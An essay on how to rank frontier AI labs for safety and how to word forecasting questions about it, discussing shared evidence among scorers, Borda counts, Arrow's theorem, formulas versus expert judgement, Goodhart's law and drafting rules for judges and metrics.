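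FLI may have relied on SaferAI even more in 2025. One of its evidence sheets, *Risk Governance* (2025), gave companies percentage scores on criteria that match SaferAI's. For example, Google DeepMind scored 16% for governance and Meta scored 15%. If the reviewers saw those scores before grading, SaferAI's judgements could have influenced FLI's grades as well as its evidence.

Shared evidence matters because it can make scorers repeat the same mistakes. If SaferAI missed a commitment in a company's framework and FLI reused its notes, both would mark the company too low, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Suppose $k$ scorings have errors of the same typical size, and each pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. Averaging the scorings then reduces error only as much as averaging this many independent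 ones:

$$k_{\text{effective}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

With five scorings and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 5/3, or about 1.7. Adding more scorings of the same kind would never bring it above 2. Nobody can calculate the real correlation without knowing how safe the labs are, but it is probably well above zero. Even scorers who work separately depend on what the companies publish, and a lab that writes well about its practices will impress them all.

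Scorers can also influence the documents they score. SaferAI helped the Emirati company G42 write its safety framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose, and G42 came third of the 12 companies with 24%. SaferAI need not have favoured G42, whose framework may have scored well because people who knew what a thorough framework should contain helped write it. But in that case, a high score from SaferAI is weaker evidence about G42 than the same score would be about a company that wrote its framework alone.

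The White House commitments study is more independent of FLI, because its researchers collected their own evidence and used their own indicators. It puts OpenAI first and Anthropic second, only one point apart out of 30. So we can be fairly confident that Anthropic does well on what outsiders can see, but its repeated first places support the claim that it is safer than OpenAI less than they appear to.

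### Merging several rankings into one

Combining different scorings might give a better ranking than any single scoring if their errors were partly independent. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that ESG ratings contain a useful signal despite their noise, especially about the relationship between ESG scores and stock returns. They don't think rating agencies should have to use one standard method, because that would entrench an imperfect measure that companies could learn to manipulate. Combining different scorings avoids this, but someone has to choose the rule for combining them.

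The Borda count, an old rule, gives a lab one point each time a scorer ranks it above another lab, and the lab with the most points wins. Another rule compares the labs two at a time and puts one above the other if a majority of scorers do.

A Borda count using the latest available row for each of the five scorers in the table of places gives Anthropic 14 points, OpenAI 8.5, Google 6 and Meta 1.5. This count splits the points for the uncertain places in the transparency index equally. Pairwise majorities produce the same order. Anthropic beats OpenAI by four scorers to one, OpenAI beats Google by three to two, and Google beats Meta by four to one. If one more of the five scorers had ranked Google above OpenAI, Google would have placed second under the majority rule and OpenAI third.

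The rules can also disagree. Suppose that three scorers rank our fictional labs Alder, Birch, Cedar, and two rank them Birch, Cedar, Alder:

| Lab | Points from the three scorers | Points from the two scorers | Borda total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 6 |
| Birch | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 7 |
| Cedar | 3 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |

Birch wins the Borda count, although three of the five scorers think Alder is safer. If Cedar goes out of business and we count again, Alder beats Birch by 3 points to 2, even though neither company has changed and no scorer has changed its view of them. Published scorings cover different companies, so anyone who merges them with a Borda count could change the winner by choosing which companies to include.

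Pairwise majorities avoid that problem but can fail to produce an order at all. Suppose that there are three scorers:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer 1 | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
| Scorer 2 | Birch | Cedar | Alder |
| Scorer 3 | Cedar | Alder | Birch |

Two of the three scorers put Alder above Birch, two put Birch above Cedar, and two put Cedar above Alder. Whichever lab we call the safest, most scorers rank another lab above it. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied such cases in the 1780s. Each scorer's ranking is consistent, and the inconsistency appears only when we combine the rankings.

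### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no clever new rule can avoid all of these problems. His theorem applies when at least two scorers rank at least three labs. It concerns rules that turn the scorers' rankings into a single ranking, which must cover every lab (ties are allowed) and contain no cycles. Arrow asked for a rule that meets four conditions:

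1. It works for every possible combination of rankings.
2. If all the scorers put one lab above another, so does the merged ranking.
3. The merged order of two labs depends only on how the scorers order those two.
4. No single scorer decides the order of every pair regardless of what the others think.

No rule meets all four conditions. The Borda count breaks the third, as Cedar's exit showed. Pairwise majorities meet the last three, but some combinations of rankings produce a cycle, which breaks the first. Copying FLI's order would meet the first three and break the fourth.

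Under the theorem, any rule that meets the other conditions must fail for some set of rankings, but it can still work for others. The rankings it fails on may be ones that no sensible scorers would produce. The five real scorings above have no cycle, and both rules give the same order.

Arrow's theorem also assumes that the rule uses only orders. Scores, unlike orders, can show that SaferAI has Meta and Google DeepMind almost level while AI Lab Watch has them far apart. If all the scorers used the same scale, we could average their scores. The averages would always give a complete order without cycles and respect unanimous verdicts, and removing Cedar would not affect Alder or Birch.

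Scorers don't share a scale. An early assessment of companies' safety policies by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave Google DeepMind 75%, before the company had published a safety framework. SaferAI gave it 20% after it had published one. The two organisations were marking different documents against different expectations, so the drop doesn't mean that Google DeepMind became less safe.

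The choice of scale can decide the order. OpenAI has 83% in the White House study and 17% on AI Lab Watch, while Google has 77% and 21%. A plain average puts OpenAI ahead, by 50 to 49. But AI Lab Watch's scores are much lower, with a top score of 27%, so the differences between them hardly affect the average. If we rescale both scorings so that the top company gets 100, Google moves ahead, by 85 to 81. However, rescaling brings back the problem with Cedar, because each company's score now depends on how well the top company did.

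Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility result still holds for scores if each scorer's scale can be stretched or shifted separately without changing what its scores mean. To avoid the result, we have to know how much a point from one scorer is worth in points from another.

We can check some ratings against results. A credit rating predicts whether a borrower will repay, so after enough defaults we can tell how accurate each agency's grades were. Berg (2025), in *Aggregate Confusion*, points out that ESG ratings have no single outcome to check against and expects them to keep diverging. Safety rankings of AI labs have a similar problem. "Least likely to contribute to a catastrophe" does describe an outcome, but we can't wait for enough catastrophes to compare the scorers' records.

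## Settling the question by judgement or by a fixed metric

No future event is likely to show which lab was safest, so anyone who needs a definite answer has to decide beforehand what will count as one. Fixed-metric resolution uses a source or formula named in advance, so the answer might be whichever lab scores highest in a particular index on a particular day. In judgement-based resolution, a named person or panel decides after considering the evidence. Forecasting sites use both methods, and their users have good reason to look for weaknesses in a question's wording because they win or lose by the answer.

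### Two forecasting questions

On the website Manifold, anyone can write a question about the future, and other people bet play money on the answer. A user called tailcalled wrote *Will AI xrisk seem to be handled seriously by the end of 2026?*, which is about existential risk from AI, and also posted it on the forum LessWrong. Tailcalled will decide the answer and warns that the question will resolve "in opinionated ways".

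The author expects a YES to require four things. Leading AI companies would have to treat existential risk openly as a central concern. A YES would also require progress on stopping a lone developer from building a dangerous system. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, would have to start taking the risk seriously or lose his influence over the matter at Facebook. The people involved would also have to take seriously the lessons of an essay about dangers that trial and error cannot fix.

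These criteria still leave much to the author's judgement. LeCun could satisfy one of them by changing jobs, even if nobody at Facebook became more careful. When a trader asked whether meeting all four would be enough, the author said that was the intention, but that companies might meet them technically with less effect than expected. The trader also asked whether half of AI safety researchers would have to agree. The author replied that the decision would depend on the researchers' arguments rather than on how many agreed. The answer would be NO if they pointed out severe gaps in the criteria, but YES if they showed that AI was more dangerous than the author had thought, because the author would still judge by the level of risk that the criteria implied when written. The author could therefore resolve the question to YES while thinking that the world's response was far too weak.

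Manifold's *Which LLM Maker will hold the top Safety Score for Spiral-Bench* can be settled without knowing what the question's author thinks about AI, because it pays out on the company whose model tops the public Spiral-Bench leaderboard on 1 January 2027. The benchmark puts each model through 30 simulated chats with another model that plays a suggestible user. Models score higher for pushing back or calming the user down, and lower for giving harmful advice or reinforcing delusions. If two models tie, the one listed first wins, and if a company missing from the list of options comes top, "Other" wins. But a company could come top because its model is good with troubled users, even if it had no protection at all against terrorists.

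Anyone betting on a judge's verdict has to predict the judge as well as the facts. Suppose a judge will say which of our fictional labs, Alder and Birch, is safer. A forecaster thinks that Alder is safer with probability $t$, and that the judge will pick whichever lab really is safer with probability $a$. The chance that the judge names Alder is then

$$P(\text{judge names Alder}) = ta + (1-t)(1-a)$$

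A forecaster who is 90% sure that Alder is the safer lab, and thinks the judge is right 70% of the time, should put the chance that the judge picks Alder at 66%. If the judge is right only half the time, that chance is 50%, however much the forecaster knows about the labs. Someone who knows only that the judge has publicly praised Alder for years may predict the decision better than someone who has studied both labs.

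The formula also works for a metric if $a$ is the chance that the metric favours the safer lab. But forecasters can study a metric's method and past results, while a judge may not yet know what he or she will think.

Forecasting sites have many questions about which company has the best model, but few if any about which lab is safest overall. Opper's *Anthropic is the safest frontier AI lab* comes close, but it has AI models vote on the claim instead of inviting bets. One model found the claim "more true than false", citing Anthropic's published research and OpenAI's decision to dissolve a safety team. Kimi K2.5 voted that it was false. Some of the voting models come from Anthropic's competitors, including Kimi, which Moonshot AI developed.

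Other questions combine the two methods. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* lists predictions about scores on a mathematics benchmark alongside "I will think that computer use has significantly improved since 2025". Manifold's *What will be true about safe AI?* resolves when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his pessimism about AI risk, agrees that "provably safe AI" exists, so it may stay open for a long time. Manifold's *Which company has the best AI model end of January?* relies on "the most widely-cited independent benchmarking sources", so someone would have to make a judgement if two of those sources ranked different companies first.

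### A panel inside an index

The AI Safety Index also combines fixed rules with judgement. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) fixes the evidence, the domains and the arithmetic, and leaves the grading to seven reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager. On 3 June 2026, the cutoff date for evidence, FLI sent them grading sheets. These explain what each indicator covers and why it matters, and give the evidence on each company. They also list related legal requirements, which reviewers may use as background but don't have to grade against.

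Reviewers grade only the domains they know about and weight the indicators as they like, and FLI averages their grades. A bet on which lab gets the top score in the next edition would be settled by a fixed metric, but that metric is itself an average of seven people's judgements.

FLI keeps individual grades confidential, which hides how far the reviewers disagree. Suppose that five reviewers grade Alder and Birch on governance, and Alder's average is about 0.3 points higher. Perhaps all five put Alder a third of a letter ahead. Or perhaps two put Alder 1.3 points ahead and the other three put Birch 0.3 ahead, which gives nearly the same average:

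$$\frac{2 \times 1.3 - 3 \times 0.3}{5} = 0.34$$

In that case most of the panel thinks Birch is better governed, but Alder still gets the higher score. A reader who could see the grades would have much less confidence in Alder's lead.

Some written comments show that the reviewers disagreed. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" on governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation against whistleblowers. The comments don't show how much the disagreement affected the grades. Confidentiality may help reviewers be frank, since an academic might not want a public quarrel with a large company. But FLI could publish the grades without names, or just the highest and lowest for each company in each domain.

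### Formulas against experts

Psychologists have compared formulas with expert judgement for almost a century. Grove and Meehl believe the first test was a study of 3,000 offenders on parole in Illinois by a sociologist named Burgess (*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, 1996). He took 21 facts about each offender, such as age and number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

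In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons. The formula did at least as well as the experts in every one, although some of the experts had more information.

Fitting the weights carefully mattered less than one might expect. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) compared teachers' ratings of 111 psychology students at the University of Oregon, made some years after admission, with three earlier predictions. One came from the admissions committee. The other two combined each student's test score, undergraduate grades and college's selectivity, one with weights fitted to past data and the other with equal weights.

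| Prediction | Correlation with later ratings | Share of the variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions committee | 0.19 | 4% |
| Formula with fitted weights | 0.38 | 14% |
| Formula with equal weights | 0.48 | 23% |

A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The last column shows the correlation squared. All three predictions were poor, but the equal weights did best. The committee's figure is the least certain because it covers only 23 of the students.

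Fitted weights can do worse than equal ones because they reflect chance patterns in a small sample. According to Dawes, they need 15 or 20 cases for each item in the formula to do better than equal weights. For FLI's six domains, that would mean at least 90 companies, and FLI has nine. Even if we knew how safe each lab really was, we couldn't find reliable weights from so few. This is a decent argument for FLI's equal weights, but Dawes first put the students' scores on a common scale so that each item varied by the same amount, and FLI doesn't do this with its domain grades.

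Dawes thinks experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he describes, doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each sample, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but the recorded features did when the researcher combined them statistically.

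A formula can even be more accurate than the expert it copies. Researchers have worked out the weights an expert seems to use and applied them mechanically to the same cases. For 26 of 29 clinical psychologists diagnosing patients from a personality test, the formula was more accurate than they were. People are influenced by the last case they saw or by irrelevant details in the file, and the formula excludes those influences.

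Larger reviews have found similar results. Grove and Meehl report on 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour, from medical diagnoses to bankruptcies. Formulas were clearly more accurate than experts in 64 studies, about equally accurate in 64, and clearly less accurate in 8. Clearly more accurate meant, for example, 60% of predictions correct against 50%. Experts' training and experience made little difference, and in most of the studies they had information that the formula lacked. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average and substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis.

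FLI's reviewers for the AI Safety Index read the evidence on up to ten indicators and combine it in their heads into one grade for the domain, much as the doctors did with severity. This research suggests that it might be better for them to grade each indicator and let a formula do all the combining.

### Why the results may not carry over to AI labs

Each of those studies had an outcome to check predictions against, such as whether an offender broke parole or a firm went bankrupt. Grove and Meehl left out studies that didn't report accuracy in numbers. Nobody can report the accuracy of a safety ranking that way, so we don't know whether formulas or experts rank labs better, and a formula may give consistent answers that are wrong.

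Dawes considered cases like this, such as an admissions committee that might want to predict a student's fulfilment in the profession, which nobody can define well, let alone measure. He suggests that the committee could still combine test scores, grades and letters of recommendation in a formula, because everyone has a fair idea that more of each is better. The formula depends on a higher mark on any item pointing to a better result, whatever the other marks are.

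Most indicators for AI labs pass this test. Better protection against theft, for example, is unlikely to make any lab more dangerous. But people disagree about whether a few indicators are signs of safety or danger. FLI treats military work as a possible harm, whereas someone who worries about hostile governments getting ahead might think that some of it makes the world safer. People also disagree about releasing a model's parameters. No formula can resolve these disagreements, because somebody has to decide whether each indicator raises or lowers a lab's score before using the formula.

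Expert opinion is a less reliable check on a ranking when the experts have already seen it. Dawes gives an example of how seeing the numbers can affect people's judgement. He predicted couples' happiness by taking how often they had sex and subtracting how often they argued. The correlation with the couples' own ratings was 0.40 in one study and 0.81 in another, possibly because the couples in the second study gave their ratings after weeks of keeping count. One person decided to get divorced after seeing the numbers. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, therefore advises asking about the relationship first and counting afterwards. Most AI experts have already seen the published rankings, so if we asked them which lab was safest and they said Anthropic, some of them would be repeating FLI's result.

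A lab can also rewrite its policies within weeks of reading how a scorer will mark them, whereas the offenders in Illinois couldn't change their ages or criminal records to suit the formula.

### What a judge can do that a metric can't

Lawyers have a similar debate about rules and standards. A speed limit of 70 miles an hour is a rule, and a law against driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) says the difference is that lawmakers decide a rule's content before people act, while a standard gets its content only afterwards. In his analysis, the choice between them depends largely on whether it costs less to work out the details in advance or case by case.

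That depends on how many people will use the result. If a rule costs $R$ more hours to write than a standard and saves $s$ hours each time somebody applies it, it is worth writing when the number of uses $n$ is large enough:

$$n > \frac{R}{s}$$

Suppose a detailed scoring formula takes 200 hours longer to write than "the judge will decide which lab is safest", but saves two hours for everyone who needs to work out what the answer will be. The formula saves time overall once more than 100 people use it. A metric therefore makes sense for a question with hundreds of bettors, or for an index that covers nine companies and 37 indicators twice a year, while a business choosing one supplier can just ask someone with sound judgement.

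Rules also include some cases that they shouldn't and miss others. An obvious rule, for example, is to give points for publishing a whistleblowing policy. FLI found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had done so, but that Google DeepMind and Meta had shared details in FLI's survey or published related material. A strict rule would give Google DeepMind and Meta zero, the same as a company with no policy, whereas a judge could give them partial credit.

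A judge can also deal with events that nobody imagined when writing the rule, which are common in AI. FLI chose its companies partly by their position on a leaderboard on 11 April 2026. DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable that day, but FLI kept it for one more edition because DeepSeek was still investing in research. DeepSeek released a new model, V4, after the selection date. In June, Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds. Anyone assessing each company's "best publicly available model" would then have had to decide whether Fable 5 counted.

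It can be unclear which document counts as a company's safety framework. In December 2025, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in addition to its existing Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues used a highly structured method but still had to decide which of the two to score, and they chose the older policy because it was more comprehensive.

The simplest advantage of judgement is that it can take account of new evidence. A judge deciding at the end of 2026 can consider the summer's break-ins by AI agents. They wouldn't count in a question tied to FLI's Summer 2026 score, because they happened or came to light after FLI stopped collecting evidence.

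### Goodhart's law and other failures of metrics

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. This can happen with safety frameworks. Before anybody scored them, a company that wrote a detailed framework had probably thought a lot about risk, because it had little other reason to write one. Once a detailed framework earns points, a careless company has a reason to write one too.

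Suppose half of all labs are careful. At first, 80% of careful labs and 20% of careless ones publish a detailed framework, so a lab that has published one is careful with a probability of 80%. Then a popular index starts to reward detail, and the figures rise to 95% and 70%. The probability is now

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.70} \approx 58\%$$

More labs now have frameworks, and we can learn much less about a lab from its framework than we used to. Stelling and colleagues accept that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for the sake of their reputations.

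Gaming of this kind isn't always bad. If a company copies a promise into its framework to gain two points, California may later be able to fine it for breaking that promise. The careless labs in the example may also have learned something from writing their frameworks. Gaming does more damage when companies can earn points by doing something that has no effect on safety.

Judges are harder to game in this way, because a company can't calculate in advance how they will rate a given paragraph. A good judge will also notice when a company seems to have written its policy to fit the marking scheme. But companies can influence judges in other ways, such as through invitations, early access to models and friendly conversations, and these leave less evidence than a rewritten policy.

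Changing the indicators every year would make it harder for companies to optimize for them, but it would also make each company's progress harder to follow. For that reason, FLI keeps its indicators mostly the same, and 35 of the 37 in the Summer 2026 edition come from the previous edition.

Metrics can also fail because of their sources. AI Lab Watch has had no update since September 2025, but its scores are still online, so a question that named it would still resolve. A benchmark's method can change halfway through a bet, and the Spiral-Bench question includes a warning about this. Sometimes the competitors supply the numbers. Manifold's *Best Lab on SWE-Bench Verified EOY 2025*, about a test of programming ability, used the scores in the labs' own press releases. That might be tolerable for programming, where rivals can rerun the test, but for safety it would mean relying on each lab's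 assessment of itself.

A leaderboard does not settle every dispute either. On Manifold, people discussing which lab would first reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of general ability, debated how to treat scaffolding, the extra software that developers build around a model. One commenter wanted to decide the question solely by the benchmark's own leaderboard, and trusted its operators to have good reasons for any change to their scaffolding policy. This is a sensible way to keep the question simple, but it still relies on the operators' judgement.

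### Scorers with something at stake

Two of FLI's ten indicators for information sharing concern FLI itself. One is whether a company answered FLI's survey. The other is whether it endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, which FLI organised and which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable.

Answering the survey gives outsiders information they would not otherwise have, and a company's attitude to superintelligence is relevant to how it will behave if it gets close to building one. But the survey answers can already earn marks on other indicators, and a company might refuse to sign because it thinks a ban would be unworkable, which is a disagreement with FLI and not necessarily a failure of safety. If reviewers count the ten indicators equally, these two indicators make up 3.3% of the total, and a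 company with full marks on both would gain about 0.14 points over one with none, too little to change the order of the top four. FLI could avoid the problem by reporting both items outside the score.

Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped with G42's framework, which created a different conflict of interest. G42 came second of 12 for governance, with 38%, behind Anthropic but ahead of OpenAI. Readers know from the disclosure to treat G42's score with caution, but not how much to lower it. SaferAI's published reasons are more useful, because a sceptic can check them against G42's framework and object to any marks that look generous. It would have been better still if someone outside SaferAI had scored G42.

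Automated judges can have conflicts of interest too. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Kimi-K2-0905 mark the chats in Spiral-Bench, and their makers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot AI, are all among the companies people can bet on. A model might give higher marks to answers that resemble its own. Using three judges reduces the effect of any one of them, but it doesn't protect a company that has no model among the judges.

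People can also be biased without having money at stake. FLI chose reviewers who had no conflicts of interest, but it acknowledges that their backgrounds still shape their judgements. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, is president of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and one of FLI's indicators is how companies have responded to proposed regulation. Her work gives her both knowledge of the subject and opinions about it. Excluding everyone with opinions would exclude the experts, so it makes more sense to choose reviewers whose opinions differ.

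### One question in three forms

"Which lab is safest at the end of 2026?" is too vague to bet on. A metric version might read:

> This question resolves to the company with the highest overall numerical score in the latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index published by 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2026.

Anthropic wins on the Summer 2026 scores. If the next edition comes out in time, its scores will decide the question instead. If it slips into January, the answer will depend on evidence almost seven months old. The choice of source matters even more than the date, so whoever writes a metric question makes the most important judgement before anyone bets. The same wording would have made OpenAI the winner if it had named the study of White House commitments, and IBM if it had named the transparency index. FAR.AI's test of safeguards would have produced no single winner,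 because it found no universal jailbreak for either Anthropic's model or OpenAI's.

A version with a single judge leaves that judgement until the end:

> This question resolves to the frontier lab that the named judge considers safest overall, based on the evidence public at 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2026.

The published evidence supports several verdicts. A judge who cares most about written precautions could pick Anthropic, which has FLI's best grade for its framework. One who cares most about finding dangers early could pick OpenAI, which FLI ranked first for risk assessment. Another might object to both companies' race towards self-improving AI and choose a lab with weaker models.

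Bettors would benefit from reading what the judge has already written about the labs. If the judge were Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch, they could start from his July 2025 ranking, which put Anthropic first, Google DeepMind second and OpenAI third, and consider what might have changed his mind since. If the judge had never published an opinion on the labs, they would have to guess how he or she would rank them.

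A panel with stated criteria is a compromise:

> Five named judges each mark every lab from 0 to 100 on its safety framework, evaluations, security and transparency, using evidence public by 31 December 2026. A lab's score on each subject is the median of the judges' marks, and its overall score is the unweighted average of its four subject scores. The lab with the highest overall score wins, and any lab within 5 points of it shares the win.

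The earlier comparison on these four subjects gives a rough idea of what such a panel might find. Anthropic's score of 65 to OpenAI's 59 would be just enough for it to win alone, but the two would have shared the win if OpenAI had got the one security point it missed. Real judges could use more recent evidence on security.

The panel uses medians so that no single judge can shift a lab's score much. If five judges give a lab 50, 60, 60, 60 and 70, both the mean and the median are 60. If one of the judges who gave 60 has a friend at the lab and gives it 100 instead, the mean rises to 68 but the median stays at 60.

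For a question that many people will bet on, or that a regulator will use, a panel is probably worth convening, because it can respond to new evidence and forecasters know roughly what it will look for. For a small bet, the metric is good enough as long as the question's title describes it accurately. "Which company will top the AI Safety Index?" is a good question, but people will misunderstand the result if somebody titles it "Which lab is safest?" The Manifold question on existential risk had the same problem, which its creator recognised, telling a reader on LessWrong that the title might have to change to match the criteria.

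### Drafting rules

A question needs an exact time when evidence stops counting and a separate time when betting stops. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's model will be ranked first as of 18 December 2026* (2026), about a test of academic knowledge, suspends forecasting on 17 December and uses the ranking at about 5 p.m. Eastern time the next day. A judge also needs a deadline for the verdict, perhaps two weeks after the evidence closes, and must ignore anything that comes out in between. Otherwise the judge would always have a reason to wait for late disclosures. Google's break-ins of May 2026 became public only in September, and any in December may also take months to come out.

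The wording should also cover what happens if the source fails. Accrue's *Which company will have the best AI model for coding* stays open if its leaderboard is unavailable when the question is due to be settled. This is fine if a website is down for an afternoon. If the owner has abandoned the source, the question needs a maximum age, such as nine months since the last update, and a second source to use if the first is too old. The wording should also specify whether a new scoring method counts if the source adopts one while the bet is open. If every source fails, the bettors should get their money back.

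The existing questions break ties by rules unrelated to merit. The Spiral-Bench question uses leaderboard order, Good Judgment Open favours whichever model reached the score first, and Accrue uses alphabetical order, under which Anthropic would win every tie with OpenAI. These rules do no harm when ties are rare, but in safety rankings a near tie is often the most accurate result, so it is fairer to split the winnings, as one commenter on ARC-AGI-3 proposed. The question should also specify which number decides the result, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for example, tie on FLI's letter grades but not on its decimal scores.

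Rules on conflicts of interest have to cover the bettors as well as the judges. Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?* bars trading by employees of the organisation that supplies the ranking and by anyone with important non-public information. For a safety question, that should exclude lab staff, who may know about unreported incidents. Judges shouldn't bet on their own questions, or work for or invest in any of the labs. A judge who has advised a lab, as SaferAI advised G42, should say so before the betting starts and let the other judges score that lab.

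Judges should publish their reasons, and panels should publish every mark. Stelling and colleagues wrote more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions for 12 companies, which is more than most questions need. A page for each lab would let bettors check that the judge applied the stated criteria and used no late evidence.

Reasons are even more useful before betting closes. On Manifold, a trader tried to find out how strict the creator of the existential-risk question was by asking whether the world handles biological risks and nuclear weapons seriously. The creator didn't feel well enough informed to answer. A judge of AI labs could do better by publishing a full verdict for an earlier date, such as the end of 2025, to show how they weigh a good framework against a bad incident.
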